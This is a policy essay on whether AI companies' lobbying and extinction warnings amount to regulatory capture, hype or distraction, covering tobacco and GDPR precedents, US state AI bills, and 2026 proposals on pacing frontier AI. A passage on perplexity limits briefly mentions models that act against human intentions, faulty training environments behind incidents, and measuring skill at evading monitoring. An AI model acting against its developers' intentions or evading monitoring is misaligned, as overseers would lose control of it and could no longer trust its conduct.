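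Sunday closing cost the bootleggers nothing, but an AI company that calls for licensing would need a licence itself. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed how a firm can profit even from a rule that raises its own costs. A firm that sells below cost to ruin a competitor loses money at once and may never get it back. If it instead raises the competitor's costs, the competitor produces less and the price rises, so the firm gains immediately. A compulsory product standard, they wrote, might shut out rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

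Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones. The dominant firm gains if the rule raises the price it can charge, at its existing output, by more than it raises its own average cost:

ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × η)] > ΔAC

Here ΔMC is the increase in a small firm's marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, and ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost. The dominant firm's market share is σ, while ε and η measure how strongly buyers' demand and the small firms' output respond to price. Suppose the dominant firm has 60% of the market, ε is 0.5 and η is 2. A rule that adds $1 to the small firms' marginal cost then raises the price by about 62 cents, and the dominant firm profits if its average cost rises by less than that. If buyers are more sensitive to price, with ε at 2, the price rises by only 29 cents. A dominant firm can therefore lose money from a rule it lobbied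 for, even if the rule raises its rivals' costs more than its own.

### Compliance costs and exemptions

Most of the cost of a safety audit is fixed, meaning it doesn't grow with the number of customers. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals fixed costs* extended Salop and Scheffman's theory to fixed costs. The table shows the effect of a rule that costs each firm $2 million a year, first with no exemptions and then with an exemption for firms with revenue under $500 million, the cut-off in California's SB 53.

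| Annual revenue | Share of revenue, no exemption | Share of revenue, with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | 0% |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $50 billion | 0.004% | 0.004% |

Without the exemption, the rule could easily close the smallest firm, while the largest would hardly notice it. With the exemption, the largest firm bears a greater burden than the smallest, though still a trivial one. A firm that has just reached the cut-off pays 0.4% of its revenue, a hundred times the largest firm's share. This is unlikely to ruin anyone, but a rule that cost $50 million a year would take a tenth of that firm's revenue and could discourage it from growing.

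Exemptions help newcomers less under some other designs, such as licensing, where an agency can refuse a newcomer or keep it waiting. Stigler cited a study in which federal review, including the delays, raised the price of natural gas by 5 to 6%. A large company can live on revenue from its existing products while it waits, but a startup may run out of money. If only large developers need a licence, a startup needs one when it has grown enough to threaten the incumbents.

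Incumbents can also gain by writing the technical standard. Yandle gave the example of London's weavers, who in the thirteenth century secured a clause in Magna Carta requiring all cloth in the kingdom to match London's dimensions. They could carry on as before while weavers elsewhere had to change. An AI standard could similarly favor one company if it required the testing method that company already used, even though other methods would make a model equally safe.

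Liability law can favour large or small firms. Suppose lawmakers require every developer to carry $1 billion of cover against accidents. A company with $50 billion in revenue might set the money aside itself, while a company with $10 million would have to find an insurer willing to price an unfamiliar risk. Without compulsory insurance, the small firm may have the advantage, because it can go bankrupt and leave victims unpaid, while the large firm has assets to lose.

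### Influence through information and shared outlook

An industry can influence a regulator without paying anyone. In 1892 Richard Olney, a lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways. He predicted that the older the commission got, the more it would "take the business and railroad view of things." Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that scholars have repeatedly quoted this letter as proof of capture, though it proves only that one interested person expected capture to happen.

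The legal scholar James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for the process Olney predicted. Officials who deal with an industry every day may adopt its assumptions and vocabulary until they can't easily imagine another approach. This can happen without their noticing, and even if they don't expect a job or a favour. Cultural capture is hard to distinguish from ordinary persuasion, since an official may agree with a company because the company is right.

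Regulators also depend on companies for technical facts, which gives companies a say in what counts as a solution. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) commissioned an expert report on less harmful tobacco products in 1999, the industry was fighting in court over whether the FDA had any authority over tobacco. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* quotes an internal Philip Morris presentation from that year that suggested working with regulators on unsettled questions, such as which components of smoke mattered and how to measure a reduction in harm. A company that helps choose that measure can influence which products meet it.

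### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, supported the June 2009 law that put it under the FDA's authority. When President Obama presented the law as a victory over special interests, a company spokesman objected, "It's important to remember we supported this" (The Washington Times, 2009). Investor's Business Daily put Philip Morris's share of the American market at about 51% and that of its nearest competitor, Reynolds American, at 28%. A spokesman for R.J. Reynolds, quoted in Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, called the law "the most anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades". According to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'*, Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, accounted for $83 million of the $155 million the industry had spent on lobbying since 2003.

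The rivals had grounds for complaint. Limits on advertising hurt a famous brand less than an unknown one. The law also exempted products on sale by 15 February 2007 from approval before marketing, while most later products needed it. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks argued in *Compromise or Capitulation?* (2009) that even a perfect law would have benefited Philip Morris, the market leader, because regulation tends to preserve the existing market.

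The company had other reasons. Glantz and colleagues described Project Sunrise, an 11-year plan begun in 1996 to restore the company's reputation, and a 1998 legal paper that would have made the government responsible for informing smokers of the risks. *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005) warned that regulation might protect the company from lawsuits and give the impression that its cigarettes were becoming safer. UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation enhance its image* (2005) reported that, in the company's own market research, 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe.

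The law also benefited the public. It let the FDA order companies to reduce nicotine, though not to zero, and it required graphic warnings, restricted marketing to young people and banned many flavours. Glantz and colleagues acknowledged these strengths but objected to three non-voting seats for tobacco interests on the scientific advisory committee, and to a clause that stopped states from setting their own product standards.

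The law's aftermath doesn't show who was right. Philip Morris still sold about half of America's cigarettes a decade later, so it kept its lead without visibly extending it. R.J. Reynolds and other competitors sued over the graphic warnings, and a federal appeals court struck down the first set in 2012. Smoking continued to decline, as it had for decades. Measuring the law's effect would require knowing how sales and smoking would have changed without it.

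### Market concentration after Europe's data protection law

Researchers got a better chance to measure effects when the European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 25 May 2018. The GDPR limits how organisations collect and share personal data, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. They repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, using a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which suppliers each site contacted.

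A week after enforcement began, the average site had cut its suppliers by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of every firm's percentage share and reaches 10,000 under a monopoly. The index for the whole market rose by 17%, from 146 to 171, which is still very low, but in advertising services it rose by 25%, from 348 to 436. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one of them, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

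The overall change didn't last. By the end of 2018 the number of suppliers and the index were both back near their starting points, though advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. The early figures are more reliable because most of the drop came within days of the deadline. Use of suppliers had been growing for years before that, and Johnson and colleagues could not say how much of the later recovery would have happened anyway, because they had no comparable group of unaffected sites. They also had no data on prices. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2020) followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose, as most suppliers lost market share and Google gained it.

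Compliance costs are only part of the likely explanation. Websites could also be fined if they mishandled data, so they had reason to keep suppliers that seemed legally safe or offered a better product. Exempting small suppliers from the paperwork would not have removed that caution. Customers of AI companies might behave the same way if they were liable for harm done by the models they bought.

### What it takes to prove capture

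Neither case proves capture by the standard that Carpenter and Moss propose. An accuser must first say what the public interest is, in terms that evidence could refute. The accuser must then show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. Finally, the accuser must show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to cause an appreciable part of it.

Stigler had reasoned in the other direction, writing that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects" (quoted by Carpenter and Moss). But almost any rule leaves somebody better off, so the existence of winners doesn't by itself show that the rule was meant to help them. Carpenter and Moss compare a motive for capture to a son's quarrel with his father days before the father's murder, which makes the son a suspect but should not be enough to convict him. They think the Civil Aeronautics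 Board probably comes closest to meeting their standard, but even there they consider the proof of the airlines' part incomplete.

Industry support for a rule doesn't prove that companies wanted protection from rivals or that they got it. A company may support a rule because it thinks the rule is right, because it prefers one national law to fifty state laws, or because it hopes to avoid something stricter. Even a company that wants to hurt its rivals may fail if lawmakers accept its endorsement but don't write the rule it wanted.

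With tobacco, there is good evidence of action and intent, and it is easy to define the public interest as less disease. Whether policy moved away from that interest depends on what the 2009 law is compared with. It probably served the public better than no regulation, but worse than the law Glantz and colleagues wanted. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture, in which an industry reduces a rule's benefits without cancelling them. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if lawmakers abolished the rule or replaced it entirely. After the GDPR, by contrast, researchers measured an outcome that favoured Google but did not show that Google had shaped the law to produce it.

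Carpenter and Moss concede that the standard may miss real cases, since companies rarely publish their intentions. Philip Morris's files, for example, became public only through litigation. The public interest is also hard to define. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that it could be inferred from the aims of existing laws, which works when officials have bent a law in the industry's favour, but not when the industry helped to write the law or when there is no law yet. Lawmakers voting on a bill cannot wait for internal documents, but they can check who would pay for compliance, who could refuse entry to a newcomer and who would write the standards.

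### Capture by preventing rules

Stigler worried about industries that obtain regulation, but an industry can also capture policy by weakening or preventing regulation. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture and believe it accounts for much of the recent alarm about captured regulators. An agency may enforce a rule weakly, or a national authority may override stricter local rules. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. To prove that this was capture, an accuser would need the same evidence of harm to the public and of intent and action by the industry.

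A mild rule can serve the same purpose. Glantz and colleagues describe how the tobacco companies accepted warning labels on cigarette packets in 1965 in return for a ban on state and local controls on cigarette advertising. The labels then helped the companies defend themselves in court. In 1970 the companies gave up advertising on television and radio, which also ended the free anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had been required to carry. Those messages had influenced people more than the advertisements had.

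Firms may find it easier to unite against a rule than behind one. Lower compliance costs help nearly all of them, while a barrier to entry can divide them, as one divided Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds. Repeal may be a good remedy for a rule that only keeps out competitors, but it would also give an industry that wanted no rule at all what it wanted. An AI company's campaign against a bill therefore deserves as much scrutiny as its support for one.

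## Which rules have AI companies sought or fought?

Up to the end of 2025, AI companies mostly lobbied to soften or stop binding rules, and the laws that some of them came to support left small firms alone. If the capture claim is right, they should instead have been asking for rules that keep out small rivals. In 2026 Anthropic began asking for the government to have the power to block models, which is much closer to what its accusers describe.

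### Licences in Washington, leniency in Brussels

Sam Altman proposed licensing AI in May 2023 and narrowed the idea within a week. It never became law. He and his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that strict control should apply only to "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than human experts. AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI 'Superintelligence' is Like Nuclear Power* reports that they wanted weaker systems to be free of licences and audits, and The Decoder quotes their warning against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar". GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, fell below the bar, and so did every model that competitors were giving away. An agency would have written the licensing test, but no existing company would have had to take it, so the licence could only have kept out future rivals.

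The EU AI Act puts heavy duties, such as risk management and human oversight, on "high-risk" uses of AI. In 2022, when the Act was still a bill, some officials wanted to count general-purpose models as high-risk by default. That September, OpenAI sent EU officials a paper, obtained by Billy Perrigo of Time magazine, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, though customers might put it to high-risk uses. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to shift the burden from the makers of large models to the firms that applied them. The text the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk.

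Altman's two positions are compatible, since the licence was for future models and the paper concerned a present one. Still, OpenAI was asking for leniency in a law that had already been drafted, while the strict rules it wanted had not been. Many of the customers who would have taken on the duties were smaller than OpenAI.

Small developers lobbied for leniency too. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed to replace binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct, partly to protect two European startups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Mistral publishes open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The final Act of 2024 was a compromise that puts the strictest duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and excuses open-weight models below that threshold from much of the paperwork.

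By May 2025, Altman had stopped supporting a licence requirement. According to the Washington Post, he told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before AI releases would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

### California, New York and Illinois

The American states produced the first binding rules aimed at catastrophic risk. Their thresholds decide most of the argument about small firms.

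| Bill | Whom it binds | Main duties | Largest fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024) | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat offences |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million |
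| RAISE Act, New York, as passed in June 2025 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations that have spent over $100 million on compute | Write a safety plan, report incidents, release no model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Roughly the same firms as SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

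Altman had said in 2023 that a compute threshold would have to change over time. Computation gets cheaper every year, so a limit counted only in operations would eventually reach small firms. SB 1047 addressed this problem by including a cost floor in dollars, which would keep small firms from being covered as computation got cheaper.

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047 anyway, as did the venture capital firm a16z and the startup incubator Y Combinator. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle the matter. Few of the startups that objected came close to the threshold, but they built products on open-weight models and worried that developers who might be liable for what strangers did with modified copies could stop releasing them. Lawmakers partly addressed this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and making anyone who spent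 more than $10 million modifying a model responsible for the result.

Both sides of the capture debate have trouble explaining Anthropic's part in the bill. In July 2024 it offered support if lawmakers made changes, including removing a proposed state agency for frontier models and reducing the state's power to act before harm occurred. A company hoping to control its regulator would be unlikely to ask lawmakers to drop the agency, but Anthropic was also asking for a weaker law, and it largely got one. It then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", adding that it wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This was nearly the opposite of the startups' objection.

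SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires each developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. Developers don't have to pass a test to sell their models, so the law is poorly suited to shutting out competitors, whatever Anthropic hoped for when it endorsed the bill. While the bill was pending, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, which would have spared OpenAI some duplicate paperwork.

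New York's bill, the RAISE Act, began stricter than SB 53. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained in June 2025 that it was too broad and that its fines could endanger smaller companies, though the bill's Senate sponsor replied that it did not cover them. TechCrunch reported that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed to scale the bill back after technology firms lobbied her. The version she signed in December resembles SB 53 and no longer forbids releasing an unreasonably risky model. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later listed RAISE among the laws his company had helped to pass, along with SB 315, a transparency law in Illinois. He left out Clark's complaints about the stricter version of RAISE.

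A second Illinois bill, SB 3444, divided the companies more sharply. It would protect AI developers from lawsuits over disasters involving deaths, serious injuries or major property damage. OpenAI backed it and Anthropic opposed it, according to ChatAI's *AI Giants Battle Over Illinois Bill That Shields Companies From Liability* (2026). A liability shield doesn't keep anyone out of the market, and small developers might like it as much as large ones, but its cost would fall on the victims.

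### Overriding the states

While some companies negotiated with the states, others tried to take away the states' power to regulate AI. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to exempt AI companies from state rules if they worked voluntarily with the federal government. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the Senate to approve the ban. Amodei wrote in the New York Times that it was far too blunt and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December, after a second attempt to block them failed in Congress.

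There is a reasonable case for a single national law, because fifty sets of rules would burden a startup with no legal department more than they would burden Google. Bloomberg Law's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reported that companies had asked for one federal transparency guideline in place of several state ones. But the ban of 2025 would have removed state rules without putting any federal rules in their place, much as federal banking agencies once set aside state mortgage laws.

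Congress had several replacements to consider by the summer of 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act, which covers catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and jobs. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The opposition from industry groups suggests that the industry had not captured the drafting.

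### Anthropic's requests in 2026

In his June essay, Amodei wrote that transparency had been the right approach while the risks were still vague, because early rules might have missed the real dangers, but he now wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test any model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release. The third party could be a public agency or one of several private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

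Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), which proposed three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require its competitors to do the same. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

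In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. In August, before the essay appeared, David Sacks had criticised Amodei's approach to regulation from the other direction. He wrote that Amodei considered frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", whereas he himself thought it "too powerful to centralize" (both quoted by Kahn).

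Whether a slowdown protects the leading company depends on its form. Suppose the leader is 10 points ahead of a challenger on some scale of capability and both gain 20 points a year, which puts the challenger six months behind. If a law halves everyone's speed, the challenger needs a year to gain those 10 points, so the leader's head start has doubled. If the law instead sets a ceiling that no one may cross yet, the leader has to stop there while the challenger catches up. Karpf's suspicion therefore fits a speed limit much better than a ceiling.

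Amodei had suggested two methods in September: limiting the computation that companies spend on capabilities research, or stopping models at capability thresholds until safety work catches up. By November he preferred the thresholds, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter post on the coming fight over AI rules. The thresholds work more like a ceiling, but a challenger can follow the leader past one only if it also passes the safety test, and a company with a large safety staff may find that easier.

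OpenAI called in September for safety standards led by the United States. Revell (2026), in *Top AI companies call for safety measures*, reported critics' warnings that regulation could stifle innovation. Foreign developers would presumably have little say in the wording of an American standard. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that was milder than either company's request. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "police yourselves".

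### A power to stop training

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation. He repeated the call for compulsory testing and embedded evaluators and added that companies should assess the risks of each new frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally. The law would let the government block training runs as well as releases. He also proposed a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement. A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to set this wait at 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself, as Parekh noted in an earlier post. If a company finished a new model every six months, the legal wait would take up a third to a half of that time.

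*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Parekh pointed out that the plan comes close to requiring a licence to train, since an agency could stop a model that posed no imminent danger. Sacks had accused Anthropic of wanting nearly the same thing a year earlier, when it was actually asking for a transparency law.

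Such a test could hurt open-weight developers most. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter dangerous requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can do none of this, and no government can reverse the release. If the examiner judges the model together with its safeguards, an open-weight model could fail a test that an equally capable closed model passes. Amodei has said he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks, but the law would need a clause to put that principle into effect.

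He also wants strong export controls on chips, a block on China's remote access to data centres, and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers). He defends these as a way to slow down at home without letting China catch up. They would also hamper Anthropic's foreign competitors, so we can't tell from the proposal whether safety or profit motivated him.

Other parts of the plan are hard to explain as self-protection. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a floor that leaves states free to go further, and he says that complying with it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. An incumbent trying to protect itself would want the opposite on both points. Anthropic had also already experienced what such powers can do when the government temporarily restricted foreign access to its Fable 5 model in June. Amodei's request for a well-defined procedure, free of "arbitrary,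 secretive judgement calls", may partly reflect that experience.

Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have promised AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto whatever they passed.

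### The proposed antitrust exemption

Amodei acknowledged in September that some kinds of coordination between companies were "legally challenging". Agreements between competitors are suspect under antitrust law, and agreements to hold back products are among the most suspect. Just Security reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had for years described antitrust law as an obstacle to working together on security. The companies' position got worse in late 2024, when the US antitrust authorities withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that the risk of an investigation may be enough to deter even cooperation that would plainly benefit the public.

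Amodei was interested in such cooperation before Anthropic existed. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes a 2017 podcast in which Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, worried about the growing number of AI organisations and asked, "Can we make them cooperate as well?" He had no market lead of his own to protect at the time. That counts against the idea that he invented the argument to protect Anthropic, though he may have gained a second reason to make it since.

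US Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, have written the exemption into a bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let companies share information about serious AI risks and agree to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI. The listed risks include help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and theft or distillation by China and other countries that US law treats as adversaries.

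Some of the safeguards are substantial. The bill requires reducing the risk to be an agreement's "exclusive purpose", which it defines as leaving no more than an "insubstantial part" for anything else. A company that relies on the exemption must prove its good faith in court. The attorney general can ask a judge to stop an agreement if the companies cannot prove their good faith, or if the agreement would probably increase the overall risk.

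Two clauses should worry small competitors. The first requires companies to send the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction before they act, but they don't need its approval, and the department must keep the notice from the public. An excluded firm could still sue over anything the exemption doesn't cover, but it might never learn that it had grounds to. Under the second, the exemption does not permit price-fixing, dividing up a market or boycotts, but this prohibition applies only to the exchange of information, not to agreements to delay or limit AI. If several leading companies agreed to deny their models to a startup they suspected of distillation, they would have to defend their purpose in court, but the bill would not explicitly forbid the boycott. Lawmakers could fix this by extending the prohibition to both kinds of cooperation.

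This bill would not set any test, and companies outside an agreement would not have to pass one. A pause that binds only its members even helps other companies, which can keep working and catch up. The danger is closer to that of an ordinary cartel, in which companies compete less and save money. Racing to outspend each other on training runs is expensive, so a lawful reason to agree to stop would be worth a great deal to the companies involved.

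Supporters introduced the bill in both chambers on 23 July 2026. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), an entry in its science bill tracker, lists five Republicans and four Democrats as House co-sponsors. Bob Latta, a Republican from Ohio, has offered a similar exemption as an amendment to another bill. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which contains his wording, protects companies that exchange information to coordinate a delay, while the Senate bill also protects an agreement to delay.

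### Limits based on perplexity

In November OpenAI suggested what companies might agree on. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits with perplexity as a shared measure, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from huge amounts of writing. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each piece of text that actually comes next, then over N pieces

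loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Better models have lower perplexity. Each company would promise not to go below an agreed perplexity until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wanted companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards required before each step up. Parekh noted that, unlike Amodei's essay of the same day, OpenAI's piece named no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement.

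Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate, but found three faults with the measure. First, loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn by reward to solve problems and write code. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported his examples in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, yet Anthropic scores their overall ability at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, Kaplan argued that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Third, he argued that a limit on pretraining alone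 would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions.

The dispute shows why it matters who writes the test. OpenAI's proposal lets companies choose the text on which they measure perplexity. Kaplan would add measures of overall ability, skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic might have benefited from a shift to reinforcement learning, for which it has thousands of training environments, but Kaplan argued against that shift and reported evidence that faulty environments had contributed to recent incidents. OpenAI also gave something up by publishing the figures, which Pachocki admitted showed competitors where the company stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

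Small firms are far below a limit set at the frontier. Such a limit would instead be a problem for a developer that published the weights of a frontier model, because the developer could not monitor other people's copies.

### What researchers have found about company influence

The best-known academic study of the subject predates these proposals. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They asked what regulatory capture would look like in the United States, which companies were trying to influence policy, and how. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others.

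Of the 17, 15 described agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems officials think about, and 13 described direct advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academics, for example through research money, and nine mentioned control of information. Seven mentioned officials' deference to prestigious companies, and seven mentioned influence over the media. These are counts of opinions in a small group, so they can't show how often any method worked. They do show that informed people's worry about capture in 2024 differed from the one Sacks made famous. Agenda-setting also matters for the perplexity dispute, because officials who adopt a company's measure may stop looking for others.

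The 2026 study that likened AI companies to tobacco and oil firms was also about subverting regulation, and it points to the same conclusion as the earlier study. Neither study could have tested Anthropic's request for a power to block training, because the request came later.

### Which episodes fit the capture claim

No episode meets the full standard of proof for capture, which requires intent by the industry, effective action by the industry, and harm to the public interest. The table groups the episodes by the kind of capture they most resemble.

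| Episode | Closest fit | What an accuser would still have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's paper on the EU AI Act | Blocking rules | That the paper changed the text, and that the change hurt the public |
| Opposition to SB 1047 | Blocking rules | That lobbying caused a veto for which Newsom gave a different reason |
| Rewriting of the RAISE Act | Blocking rules | That the stricter version would have prevented more harm |
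| Ten-year ban on state AI laws | Blocking rules, without success | That companies wanted no rules, and not simply one national rule |
| OpenAI's support for SB 3444 | Blocking liability | That the shield would leave the public worse off |
| Altman's licence of 2023 | Neither, once he had narrowed it | That he expected rivals to reach the threshold and fail |
| Anthropic's support for SB 53 | Neither | That publishing a safety plan keeps anyone out |
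| Perplexity limits | Neither so far | That companies chose the measure to suit themselves |
| Antitrust exemption | Obtaining rules, in part | That companies would use it to exclude rivals or to save money |
| Anthropic's plan for a power to block models | Obtaining rules | That Anthropic means to exclude rivals, and that the law would do so |

The record supports an accusation of capture more often when companies resisted rules than when they asked for them. Sacks chose a weak case in October 2025. He would have a better one today, because an agency that can stop training could protect Anthropic if the agency set the wrong test. But there is no bill yet, and the essays leave open whether revenue or training cost would exempt smaller developers, how an examiner would treat open weights, and who could appeal a refusal.

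## Are the warnings hype or a distraction?

A company can profit from frightening people without getting any law passed, so its lobbying record can't settle the hype claim or the distraction claim. The hype claim doesn't explain well why company leaders talk about extinction, since at least two of the most prominent did so before they had a company, but it better explains how they use their belief in that risk when they need money. On the distraction claim, experiments have found that reading about extinction doesn't make people worry less about the harm AI does now. Nobody seems to have measured whether the warnings divert lawmakers' time or research funding from that harm.

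### Alexander's case against a corporate plot

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, directly attacked both claims in October 2026. He called the hype, distraction and capture stories "clearly false" and gave three reasons. First, AI experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside them. Second, the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before there was an industry. Third, such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". The first two reasons are factual claims that others can check, while the third depends on whether the warnings do a company more harm than good.

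### Surveys of AI researchers

Alexander's first argument relies mainly on a survey that Katja Grace and her colleagues conducted in 2024 of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics without ties to a company, so they had no AI product to advertise. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority.

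An earlier and larger survey by the same team, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gave slightly lower figures. In October 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers, and between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The range is wide because the survey asked about extinction in several ways. The "over half" of 2024 may reflect growing worry, a different wording or both. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 results for one version of the question, which 1,321 people answered. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, because a minority with very high estimates pulled up the average.

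Critics doubt that the people who answer such surveys are typical. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* attacked the 2023 results, and only about 15% of the researchers invited that year took part. Grace and colleagues tested for bias in who responded, and the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, attributes the method's poor reputation to misunderstandings. Self-selection can matter a lot in extreme cases. When organisers asked the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk an adapted version of the same question, the median answer before the event was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. Conference authors who agree to a general survey about AI are surely a less skewed group, but nobody knows what the other 85% would have answered.

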